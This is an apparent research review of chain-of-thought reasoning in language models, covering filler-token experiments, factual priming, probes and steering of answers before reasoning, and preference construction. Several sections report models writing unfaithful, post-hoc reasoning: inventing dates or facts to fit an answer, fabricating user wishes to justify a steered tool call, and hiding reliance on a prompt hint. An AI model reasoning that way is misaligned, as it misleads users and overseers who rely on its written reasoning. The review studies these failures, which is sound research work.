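Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly evaluate arithmetic expressions or solve systems of linear equations unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem. The proof relies on a widely believed assumption in complexity theory. If the transformer can write out the steps, five layers and a fixed width are enough for arithmetic expressions. The researchers describe the written steps as increasing the model's "effective depth" in proportion to the length of the solution.

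The number of steps a model writes affects what it can compute, too. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes what a transformer can compute when it reads *n* tokens and then writes a given number of steps. With no steps, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve. Writing about log *n* steps adds little. With about *n* steps, it can simulate any machine that reads one symbol at a time and updates a limited memory, as the running tally does. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These results apply to idealized transformers with suitable parameters, which training may not find.

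Meaningless tokens add much less computational power than written reasoning steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that a transformer given any polynomial number of blank tokens still can't solve problems outside TC⁰. The blanks let it do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because a blank carries no result back to the bottom layer. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, for one simplified type of transformer, the number of written steps needed to solve the odd-or-even problem grows only in proportion to the length of the string, whereas the number of meaningless dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial.

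### Dots in place of reasoning

In early experiments, replacing a model's reasoning with filler text didn't improve its accuracy. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced a 175-billion-parameter model's reasoning with strings of dots on eight multiple-choice tests. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%, but the dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the tests and slightly lowered it on some.

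Other researchers trained models to use filler. The method in *Think before you speak* (2023) inserts "pause" tokens at random points in the training text, without training the model to predict them. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny transformer to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. It failed when it had to answer immediately but reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer. It learned to use the dots only if its training also included worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel, such as adding up every pair. Solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it, as one would expect if dots allow more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence.

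Some large recent models benefit from filler without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked DeepSeek V3 addition questions, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. Putting 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters between the question and the answer raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On chains of simple equations, filler raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, and Qwen 3 480B, another large model, gained nothing on the addition questions.

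The researchers then decoded the model's internal states at the dots. When the model had to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, for example, the first number tended to appear at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got this kind of question wrong, the two numbers were usually present but the sum was missing. In another test, the researchers replaced the states at the dots with those from a question about a different fact. The model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, so it was using what it had computed at the dots.

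When the model solved the equations with filler dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from layer to layer as when it answered immediately, but they were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. Brauer and colleagues compared these patterns by eye and on only one task, but they fit the theory that filler gives the same single pass more positions to compute in.

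These results also mean that an improvement from filler does not prove that the model had stored the answer. DeepSeek V3 probably had the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon in memory, but it worked out their sum without writing anything. In the equation problems, it had to work out every intermediate value.

### Facts that sampling rarely reaches

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues applied the filler test to factual questions, which usually require no calculation. They first measured how much thinking helped Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected selection from SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions items ask who wrote a book, whom someone married, which label represents a musician or which company makes a product.

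The researchers sampled up to 100 answers per question and calculated pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If each independent sample is correct with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>.

Suppose thinking raises *p* from 5% to 50%. Even with thinking off, 100 attempts would include at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time. Now suppose thinking raises *p* from 0.05% to 5%. Then 100 attempts would include a correct answer about 5% of the time with thinking off and 99.4% of the time with it on. A gap that persists at 100 attempts therefore suggests that thinking brings out answers the model would otherwise almost never give.

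Thinking raised pass@*k* for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain often grew with *k*. In some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, pass@*k* nearly doubled. Part of that gain may come from the sampling settings. Qwen3-32B sampled from the most likely tokens that made up 95% of the probability with thinking on, but only 80% with thinking off, which made rare answers less likely. Gemini-2.5-Flash used the same settings in both modes and still improved.

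Varied guesses can also raise pass@*k*, especially for questions about a year. The EntityQuestions results are more convincing here because the researchers chose question types with many possible answers.

Thinking didn't seem to help by breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions require only one step, and the researchers found no sign of a larger benefit on the others, although there were too few of those to compare precisely.

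Answering correctly more often doesn't always make a model more consistent, because a model that nearly always gives the same wrong answer contradicts itself less than one that is right half the time.

Some of the same researchers had already found signs of facts that models store but almost never produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three small open models without a thinking mode. They measured a model's knowledge of a fact by how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones:

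*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

One calculation of *K* used scores based on the probabilities the model gave to its output. The other used scores from a simple classifier, trained on other questions to recognize correct answers from the model's internal states. The classifier's scores showed 40% more knowledge on average, ranging from 14% more for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

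For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the correct answer to the list by hand, and the classifier ranked it above every incorrect answer on 9% of the questions. This suggests that the model had stored something about the answer. But recognizing an answer is easier than recalling it, and the classifier might rank a name highly just because it looks plausible. The ranking is strong evidence only if the classifier would rarely rank an incorrect name first when that name was added by hand.

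### Repeating "Let me think."

For the filler test, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and then had the model answer the question. The table shows its accuracy on a single sample, along with two results for selected chains of thought.

| What came before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
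| Nothing (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| "Let me think." repeated | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Only reasoning that recalled facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Only reasoning whose recalled facts were all correct | 31.3% | 59.8% |

Filler seems to recover most of the benefit of thinking, but the comparison is approximate. The last three rows leave out 25 of the SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 of the EntityQuestions ones, because the model never produced one of the kinds of reasoning being compared. Depending on how it did on those questions, its accuracy with full reasoning on all 1,000 could be from 27.2% to 29.7% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 54.7% to 58.6% on EntityQuestions. Filler therefore recovered between about 60% and 85% of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and at least 75% on EntityQuestions. Those figures are for a single sample, and filler of any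 length fell short of full reasoning when larger numbers of samples were taken into account.

Some of the benefit might have come from thinking mode itself, for example if the model had seen more training examples in that mode. The researchers therefore also tried a single "Let me think." in thinking mode. Repeating the phrase worked better, and the two versions differed only in length, so the extra computation must have helped. The gains in the table could still include some benefit from the mode.

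One question was when the food scientist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. With thinking off, the model answered 2019. In its own reasoning, it restated the question and planned a web search it couldn't carry out, then gave the correct year, 2018. It also answered correctly after the repeated phrase, but not after the single one.

On SimpleQA-Verified, longer filler helped more up to about 2,048 tokens, but the benefit shrank at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. The researchers don't explain the decline, though such long repetition is probably unlike anything in the model's training.

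The suggestion that the extra tokens let the model get around the depth limit of a single pass is unlikely to be right, given the proofs about blank tokens. Repeating a fixed phrase adds only width, meaning more computation in parallel. That may still be enough for recall if the model can follow several associations with Pennington's name at the same time.

The gains on factual questions fit the bottleneck account better than any other result on filler. "Let me think." contains no information about Pennington, and a model can't calculate the year of an award as it can calculate a sum. If the model answers correctly after this filler, it must have used stored information, unless it made a lucky guess.

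### Recalling related facts

Since filler didn't recover the whole benefit, Gekhman and colleagues also tested the content of the reasoning. Gemini-2.5-Flash's chains of thought on these questions contained lists of possible answers and related facts more often than step-by-step arguments, which were rare. The researchers suspected these facts made the answer easier to recall. They call this effect factual priming, after the way thinking of one concept makes related ones easier for people to remember.

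To test this, they used a language model to extract the facts from each chain of thought. They removed facts that repeated the question or revealed either the correct answer or the one the tested model had given. Then they gave the tested model the remaining facts and asked the question again with thinking off.

In one question, the researchers asked the model to name the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking off, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named the tenth, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement about Birendra and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off, and it still answered correctly. When they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

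On both sets of questions, the facts helped considerably more than meaningless text. When the facts replaced its chain of thought, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full reasoning, while using far fewer tokens.

The filter left in facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question. For example, if the question asks who wrote one novel, a remaining fact might name the same person as the author of another, and the model could copy the name. The researchers therefore tried a stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer. The remaining facts helped less, but still considerably more than meaningless text.

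Factual priming can involve both retrieving stored facts and working out new ones. The model had probably stored the order of the kings, and the list helped it retrieve the next name. But it may not have stored the fact that Birendra was the tenth king, and may instead have worked that out by counting.

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, found that content also matters for harder multiple-choice questions. They had one model write out its reasoning, altered the text, and had a model answer using the altered version. In one set of 1,500 examples, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning and 84.2% with the original reasoning. Shuffling the sentences lowered accuracy only to 83.5%, but shuffling all the words lowered it to 69.6%. Removing sentences that stated the answer made little difference.

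Wikipedia passages on the same topic, of about the same length, gave almost no benefit. They allowed the model as much extra computation as the reasoning did, so computation alone can't explain the gain, although unhelpful text may also have distracted the model. The order of the steps can still matter when a model writes them, despite the results for shuffled text. For example, a model that multiplies numbers in stages has to do the stages in order, but another model can still find the intermediate results in a shuffled copy.

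### When the recalled facts are wrong

If recalled facts help, invented ones might lead the model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each extracted fact by searching the web, then compared chains of thought whose facts were all correct with those with at least one false statement. On SimpleQA-Verified, the model answered correctly after 41.4% of the chains with only correct facts and 26.4% of those with a false statement. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

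Question difficulty could explain much of this gap, because a model that knows little about a topic is likely both to invent facts and to answer wrongly. The researchers therefore compared reasoning with false facts and reasoning with only correct facts within each question, using questions that had at least 10 chains of thought of each kind. They plotted the share of correct answers after false facts against the share after correct facts and fitted a line. The slope was below 1 on both datasets (0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions), which they take as evidence that false facts do harm.

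A slope below one does not establish that false facts do harm, because random variation in the horizontal measure also flattens a fitted line. With only 10 chains of thought, a question that the model gets right half the time could easily come out at 30% or 70%. The average difference between the two shares would be a better measure. Inserting a false fact into an otherwise unchanged chain of thought would be a more direct test.

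An invented fact could still cause a wrong answer. If the model added a nonexistent fourth king of Nepal to its list, the tenth name would be Mahendra, who was really the ninth king. That would be an error in construction, because the model would be counting correctly from a premise it had made up. If it invented the extra king in one sample but not in another, it would contradict itself even though it had stored the correct order.

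### What reinforcement learning adds

Research on mathematics seems to conflict with the finding that thinking lets a model reach new answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then solved more problems. On one test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

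Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the original model's successful solutions to 25 grade-school problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

Yue and colleagues compared models that were trained differently and let both write out their reasoning, whereas *Thinking to Recall* compared the same model with its reasoning on and off. A model could therefore need a chain of thought to reach an answer, even if reinforcement learning only makes it produce useful chains more often.

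The mathematics results suggest that models could already find solutions before the training, not that they had stored the answers. A model that solves a competition problem once in 128 attempts has probably worked out the answer on that attempt.

The limit that Yue and colleagues found isn't fixed. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training has trouble going beyond it. A common method samples a group of attempts at each problem and gives attempt *i* a reward *r*<sub>i</sub> of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. It then adjusts the model according to

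*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − *r̄*) / (σ + ε),

where *r̄* is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every *A*<sub>i</sub> is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. Cai and colleagues then tried three rounds of training, each starting with a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of the model's ability and ending with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the original models. Yue and colleagues found that models could solve new problems after learning from a stronger model's solutions. In both cases, the training solutions came from outside the model, so the improvement can't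 be due only to easier access to what the model already knew.

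## Is the answer settled before the reasoning begins?

Reasoning can determine a model's answer only if the answer is still open when the model starts to write. If the model is going to say "yes" whatever it writes first, its chain of thought may just be an argument for "yes". Researchers check this by trying to predict the final answer from the model's internal state just before the first word of reasoning.

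### How a probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a score. To build one for yes/no answers, researchers can record the activations at the last token before the reasoning on several hundred questions, and note which answer the model eventually gives to each. They average the activations for the questions that ended in "yes" and for those that ended in "no", then subtract:

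**w** = **μ**<sub>yes</sub> − **μ**<sub>no</sub>.

The result is a direction, **w**, in the space of activations. The more closely the activations on a new question point along **w**, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Researchers usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

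A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about the coming answer, but *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) points out that the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers use steering, which means adding a multiple of **w** to the activations while the model writes. If this turns "no" into "yes" more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction does, **w** probably has something to do with how the model produces its answer.

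### Early answers to yes/no questions

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used this method on five small, non-reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They told the models to think step by step about four kinds of question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a few premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

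Before the models had written any reasoning, the probes predicted their answers almost perfectly on anachronisms and social questions, with an AUC of at least 0.988 for every model. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 for sport and from 0.69 to 0.88 for logic. The researchers also took 50 correct responses of each kind and either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or edited it to support the wrong answer. The table gives the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B.

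| Task | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by removing the reasoning | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 87.4% → 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Social questions | 89.8% → 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Sport | 77.8% → 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logic | 65.4% → 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe did worst on logic, where reasoning improved accuracy most. One would expect this if the model worked out many of those answers as it wrote.

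On anachronisms, the probe predicted both the model's mistakes and its correct answers. If it had detected only whether a sentence contains an anachronism, its AUC would have been about 0.88, because the model's answers were right about 88% of the time. The activations therefore contained the answer the model was going to give, whether or not it was correct.

An answer that a probe can read can still change. Gemma's answers about sport were easy to predict, yet removing the reasoning changed half of the correct ones. Removing the reasoning hardly changed its answers about anachronisms, but misleading reasoning overturned most of them.

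Steering along **w** changed more answers than random pushes of the same size in every model and task. The difference was clearest in the larger models, where random pushes changed few answers. When the researchers steered one model towards "yes" on a question about Lionel Messi taking a free throw, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player. In another case, a model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then rejected the statement that they were.

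Strong steering often damaged both the premises and the logic of a response. In a sample of 200 altered responses, a judge model found 108 with some false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Another 47 argued validly from a false premise, and 40 drew the wrong conclusion from true premises.

Cox and colleagues also kept steering while the model wrote its final answer, so the steering may have changed some answers directly, without altering anything settled beforehand. When they repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the probes were considerably weaker on everything except anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random pushes did.

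### Decisions about using a tool

Reasoning models do commit early on another kind of decision, whether to call a tool (an outside program such as a weather service) or reply without one. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two sets of requests. Probes predicted the decision before the first token of reasoning with an AUC above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and request set. These early predictions matched the probes' readings at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

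The researchers then steered 100 decisions in each direction for each model and test. Steering at the highest strengths reversed 11% to 79% of them, although the paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. Steering with a vector taken from an unrelated true/false task reversed none.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play the song. With steering, it notes that the tool only adjusts the volume, considers what the user might want, and sets the volume to 100.

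Two other language models compared the steered responses with the originals. On one test, their judgments agreed in 58 cases where steering had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of those, they found that the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes to justify the call. When the model was steered away from a tool call, its reasoning more often became longer and more hesitant.

These experiments show that steering a model's activations can change its decision, and that its reasoning often supports the changed decision. They are weaker evidence that the decision was settled beforehand, because the researchers took the steering direction from activations before the reasoning but applied it throughout the reasoning. Steering towards a tool call also worked more often with thinking on than off (62% versus 29% for Qwen3-4B on one test). If the decision had been final before the reasoning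 began, thinking should not have made it easier to change.

### What else a probe might detect

A probe can predict a model's decision by detecting something in the prompt. In the tool experiments, for example, some requests came with no suitable tool, and a probe that detected this could often predict the decision even if the model had not yet made one.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, controlled for this by comparing their probe with a classifier that saw only the text. Qwen3-8B followed a conversation among several people and decided whether to speak up, for instance to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the reasoning, the probe's AUC was 0.664, barely above the text-only classifier's 0.631. It stayed near that level for most of the reasoning, then rose sharply to 0.976 at the end. By then the model had written out its argument, so Mendi and Bent warn that a probe at that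 point may only recover information already in the text.

The same method could detect an early decision when there was one. After Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the model to decide immediately, the probe reached an AUC of 0.997 before the model answered.

The reasoning also affected the original model's behavior. With thinking off, it spoke up at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2% with thinking on. Part of this difference came from having a reasoning passage at all, but the content also mattered. When the researchers kept the first half of the reasoning, the model's decisions were closer to its usual ones than when they replaced all of it with neutral filler.

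How early the answer is settled also seems to depend on the kind of question. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used probes that combine activations from many tokens in *Reasoning Theater*, because probes that read one token at a time failed in the middle of long reasoning. On general-knowledge questions that mostly require recall, the probes predicted the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with high accuracy from the start, but another model that read the reasoning could not identify the answer until later. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' predictions began near chance and improved as the reasoning progressed. Stopping a model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the general-knowledge questions but only 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

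Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe could also mistake a candidate for the final answer when the model is only considering it. A model that considers several candidates writes their names, and just before each name its activations must contain the information needed to write it.

They tested the idea on invented puzzles with several candidate answers. They took responses in which Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate but eventually got the puzzle right, and trained two probes on the activations just before the wrong name. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The other identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar.

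Han and colleagues couldn't establish the same thing for a reasoning model. When they tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on multiple-choice questions, the probe again seemed to follow the next option, but a control failed. Training the probe on shuffled labels should have reduced its accuracy to chance, about 33%, but it still scored 42.6% because models tend to discuss the options in order, which makes the next letter partly predictable. The researchers withheld judgment. Their steering experiment also failed its check, changing none of 400 answers that it should have been able to change.

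A further experiment, with rules fixed in advance, had the opposite result. Qwen3-8B answered general-knowledge questions with thinking on, and the researchers applied probes at moments when the next option the model would mention differed from its final answer. The probes identified the final answer 63 percentage points more often than a baseline that always picked the most common letter, and the next option only 23 points more often. They identified the final answer well above the baseline rate even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probes picked the model's own wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%.

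This objection therefore applies mainly to probes placed mid-reasoning, just before the model names a candidate. It applies less to Cox and colleagues' probes, which read the activations before the first word, when the model was usually about to state a premise.

### Opposite questions, the same answer

The questions that Arcuschin and colleagues asked in both orders show most clearly how reasoning can support a contradiction. They had another model examine how the reasoning supported the incompatible answers in the pairs they counted as contradictory, where the errors followed a general leaning towards "yes" or "no". The model answering the questions might change the facts, switch to a different kind of argument, or both. The table covers the nine models with the highest rates.

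| Model | Contradictory pairs | Of these, facts changed | Of these, arguments switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76% | 28% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) | 3.25% | 73% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 36% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88% | 41% |
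| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 1.84% | 14% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68% | 22% |

The other models' rates were below 0.5%, including 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of their pairs are still ambiguous, which can't explain the high rates but makes rates this low hard to interpret. For example, one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's contradictions concerned the area of the city of Mérida, which is 27 or 59 square kilometres depending on the source.

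One pair of questions concerned two Indian films. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on answered "yes" 25 times out of 25 when asked whether *Taal* was released later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and 23 times out of 25 when asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* was released later than *Taal*. Each argument was valid given the dates it used, and the model always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999. But it dated *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 when answering the first question (to 1990 in one response) and after 1999 when answering the second.

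The researchers then asked directly when *Puratchikkaaran* came out. With thinking off, the model said it had no specific information. With thinking on, it gave 1987 twice, 2008, 2008–2009 and 2013. If it had guessed dates the same way when answering the first question, it would have said "yes" only about 40% of the time, so the wording of that question must have influenced the date. Perhaps the model settled on "yes" first and invented a date to fit, or perhaps the words "later than *Puratchikkaaran*" made an early date more likely, and "yes" followed from that.

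Probes give some support to the idea that the model leans toward "yes" or "no" before it reasons. Arcuschin and colleagues calculated how often Llama 3.3 70B said "yes" to each type of question, such as which of two films came out later. They then trained probes on activations from before the reasoning to predict this rate for types of question that weren't in the training data. The best probe accounted for about two thirds of the variation, although that figure is probably a little high because they chose the best of many layers and positions. The probe predicts a leaning across a whole type of question, so it can't show that the answer to any particular question was already fixed.

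Differences in recall can't explain every case either. In the typical model, the argument changed but the facts did not in 18% of the contradictory pairs. For instance, when asked which of two Californian ZIP codes lay further west, Gemini 1.5 Pro sometimes used the premise that the numbers rise from west to east. When the question named the codes in the other order, it sometimes used the premise that they rise from east to west.

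These models are old by current standards. Graham and colleagues found that newer models rarely took incompatible positions on clear-cut questions, but their test repeated each question without reversing it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) examines a related bias in newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, with different amounts of reasoning. However, its questions concern moral judgment rather than facts such as dates or distances.

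A hint in the prompt can have the same effect as a leaning towards "yes". *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) studied cases in which a model adopts an answer suggested in the prompt and argues for it without mentioning the suggestion. Probes of the model's activations before it started reasoning predicted this about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole argument.

### The same reasoning, opposite answers

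Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. The reasoning about the film dates is probably unfaithful, because it presents the dates as recalled facts when they depended on how the question was phrased. Reasoning can also be unfaithful when it stays the same while the answer changes.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, asked eight models 200 factual questions and showed them documents that gave a wrong answer. In one version, the model saw the document after it had answered. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. For 71 combinations of model and obscure fact, the model accepted the document's claim in one version and rejected it in the other.

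The reasoning behind these opposite answers was nearly as similar as the reasoning behind matching ones. On a scale where identical texts score 1, opposite answers scored 0.784 and matching answers 0.817, while random pairs of responses about different questions averaged 0.140. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice considered a claim that Tsutomu Seki is a politician. Both times, it recalled that Seki is a Japanese astronomer who helped discover a comet in 1965 and teaches guitar. It first concluded that another Tsutomu Seki might be a politician, but rejected the claim the second time. It rated its confidence at 4 out of 5 in both cases.

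The scores may overstate how detached the reasoning is from the answer, because they compare the general meaning of two texts, and two descriptions of the same astronomer will be similar whatever they conclude. The prompts could also explain a change in the answer, since only one told the model to trust its own knowledge. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed along with its answer, but no model had more than 13 of these reversals, so the differences between models are uncertain.

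In this example, the model had stored facts about Seki and recalled them both times. But it gave the document a different weight each time, and the recalled facts didn't determine that weight.

### Settled early, but not necessarily stored

If an answer is fixed before the reasoning starts, the written steps didn't produce it, but the model may still have worked it out while reading the question. Cox and colleagues used logic puzzles that supply their own premises, such as the order of three books on a shelf, so the model can't have already stored the answers. The probe could still predict Gemma 2 9B's answers fairly well before the reasoning began.

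Those predictions may even have contained more information than the model's immediate answers did. Reasoning raised accuracy on the puzzles by 24 percentage points, so it must have changed at least 24% of the answers. If the activations had contained only the model's immediate answer, the AUC would have been at most about 0.76, assuming an even split between "yes" and "no", but it was 0.878. Perhaps the activations already leaned slightly towards some correct answers that the model failed to give when it had to reply at once, as the bottleneck account would predict. The comparison is rough because the worked examples in the immediate-answer prompts omitted the reasoning, and because the AUC also gives credit for weak leanings.

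Asking questions in both orders would help to identify what a probe detects. If it predicts "yes" for both "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?", it is detecting a response to the wording. If it predicts "yes" for the first and "no" for the second, both predictions imply that the Danube is longer, which is much better evidence that the model is using what it has stored about the rivers.

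The most useful cases would be those where the model says "yes" to both questions with thinking off and answers both correctly with thinking on. If the activations before the reasoning already favoured the Danube in both orders, the answer was already available and the reasoning would have removed whatever kept the model from giving it. If they favoured "yes" in both orders, the reasoning must have changed that, either by recalling the lengths or by comparing them.

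## When does reasoning produce an answer that was not stored?

A model probably read the lengths of the Danube and the Rhine during training, but it can't have stored an answer about a newly invented gamble or a patient nobody has described to it before. When its answers about new cases like these agree with one another, the agreement must come from something the model does while answering, so these cases are the best evidence for the construction account.

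### Preferences made on request

Psychologists had earlier proposed a similar idea about people. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) describes an experiment at the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas in which each player considered two bets. The safer bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The riskier one had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Players first chose the bet they would rather play, then named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

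According to Slovic, people use different methods for the two tasks. When choosing, they focus mostly on the chance of winning. When setting a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, often not far enough. Slovic concludes that people construct preferences about complex or unfamiliar options on the spot rather than reading them off a "master list." *The construction of preference* (2006), a later book on this research, deals with the puzzle of what it means for a preference to exist if equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings.

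Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, since 11 × 12 − 1 × 24 and 2 × 79 − 10 × 5 both come to 108, and 108/12 is 9. A player who did this calculation and used the result would have given both bets the same price. The contradiction would have disappeared, even though the player had no stored preference between the bets.

The political scientists Zaller and Feldman propose a related theory of opinion polls in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argue that most people hold conflicting considerations about most political issues and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. One teacher they interviewed strongly favoured more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and didn't mention education.

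On this theory, thinking could make answers steadier without uncovering a stored one. Suppose 80% of the considerations in someone's head favour more spending. If only one comes to mind in each interview, two interviews produce opposite answers 32% of the time. If five come to mind and the person answers with the majority, that falls to 11%. This is a version of the mixed case, because the person had stored the considerations but not the answer.

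Zaller and Feldman's own figures give no reason to think that a moment's reflection made people more consistent. They asked some people to talk about the issue before answering and others only afterwards. Across three issues, about 77% of those who talked first gave the same answer a month later, compared with 83% of the others. The groups aren't quite comparable, because the figures leave out people who made no usable remarks, who were probably more common in the second group.

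### Calculating the value of a gamble

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave language models a simpler choice between a gamble, with a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a 50% chance of nothing, and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They offered the model each of the eleven sure amounts 50 times, then estimated its certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it would pick each option half the time.

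The gamble's expected value, or average payoff, is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. A model that maximizes the average payoff chooses the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 11 over the gamble. If it takes the sure amount when the options tie at 10, it switches somewhere between 9 and 10. That would explain why the researchers treat a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 as perfectly risk-neutral.

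A consistently risk-averse model would switch earlier. If it valued *x* tokens at √*x*, for example, the gamble would be worth 0.5 × √20, or about 2.24, the same as a sure 5 tokens. Its choices could be just as steady, so steadiness alone doesn't show that a model is calculating the average.

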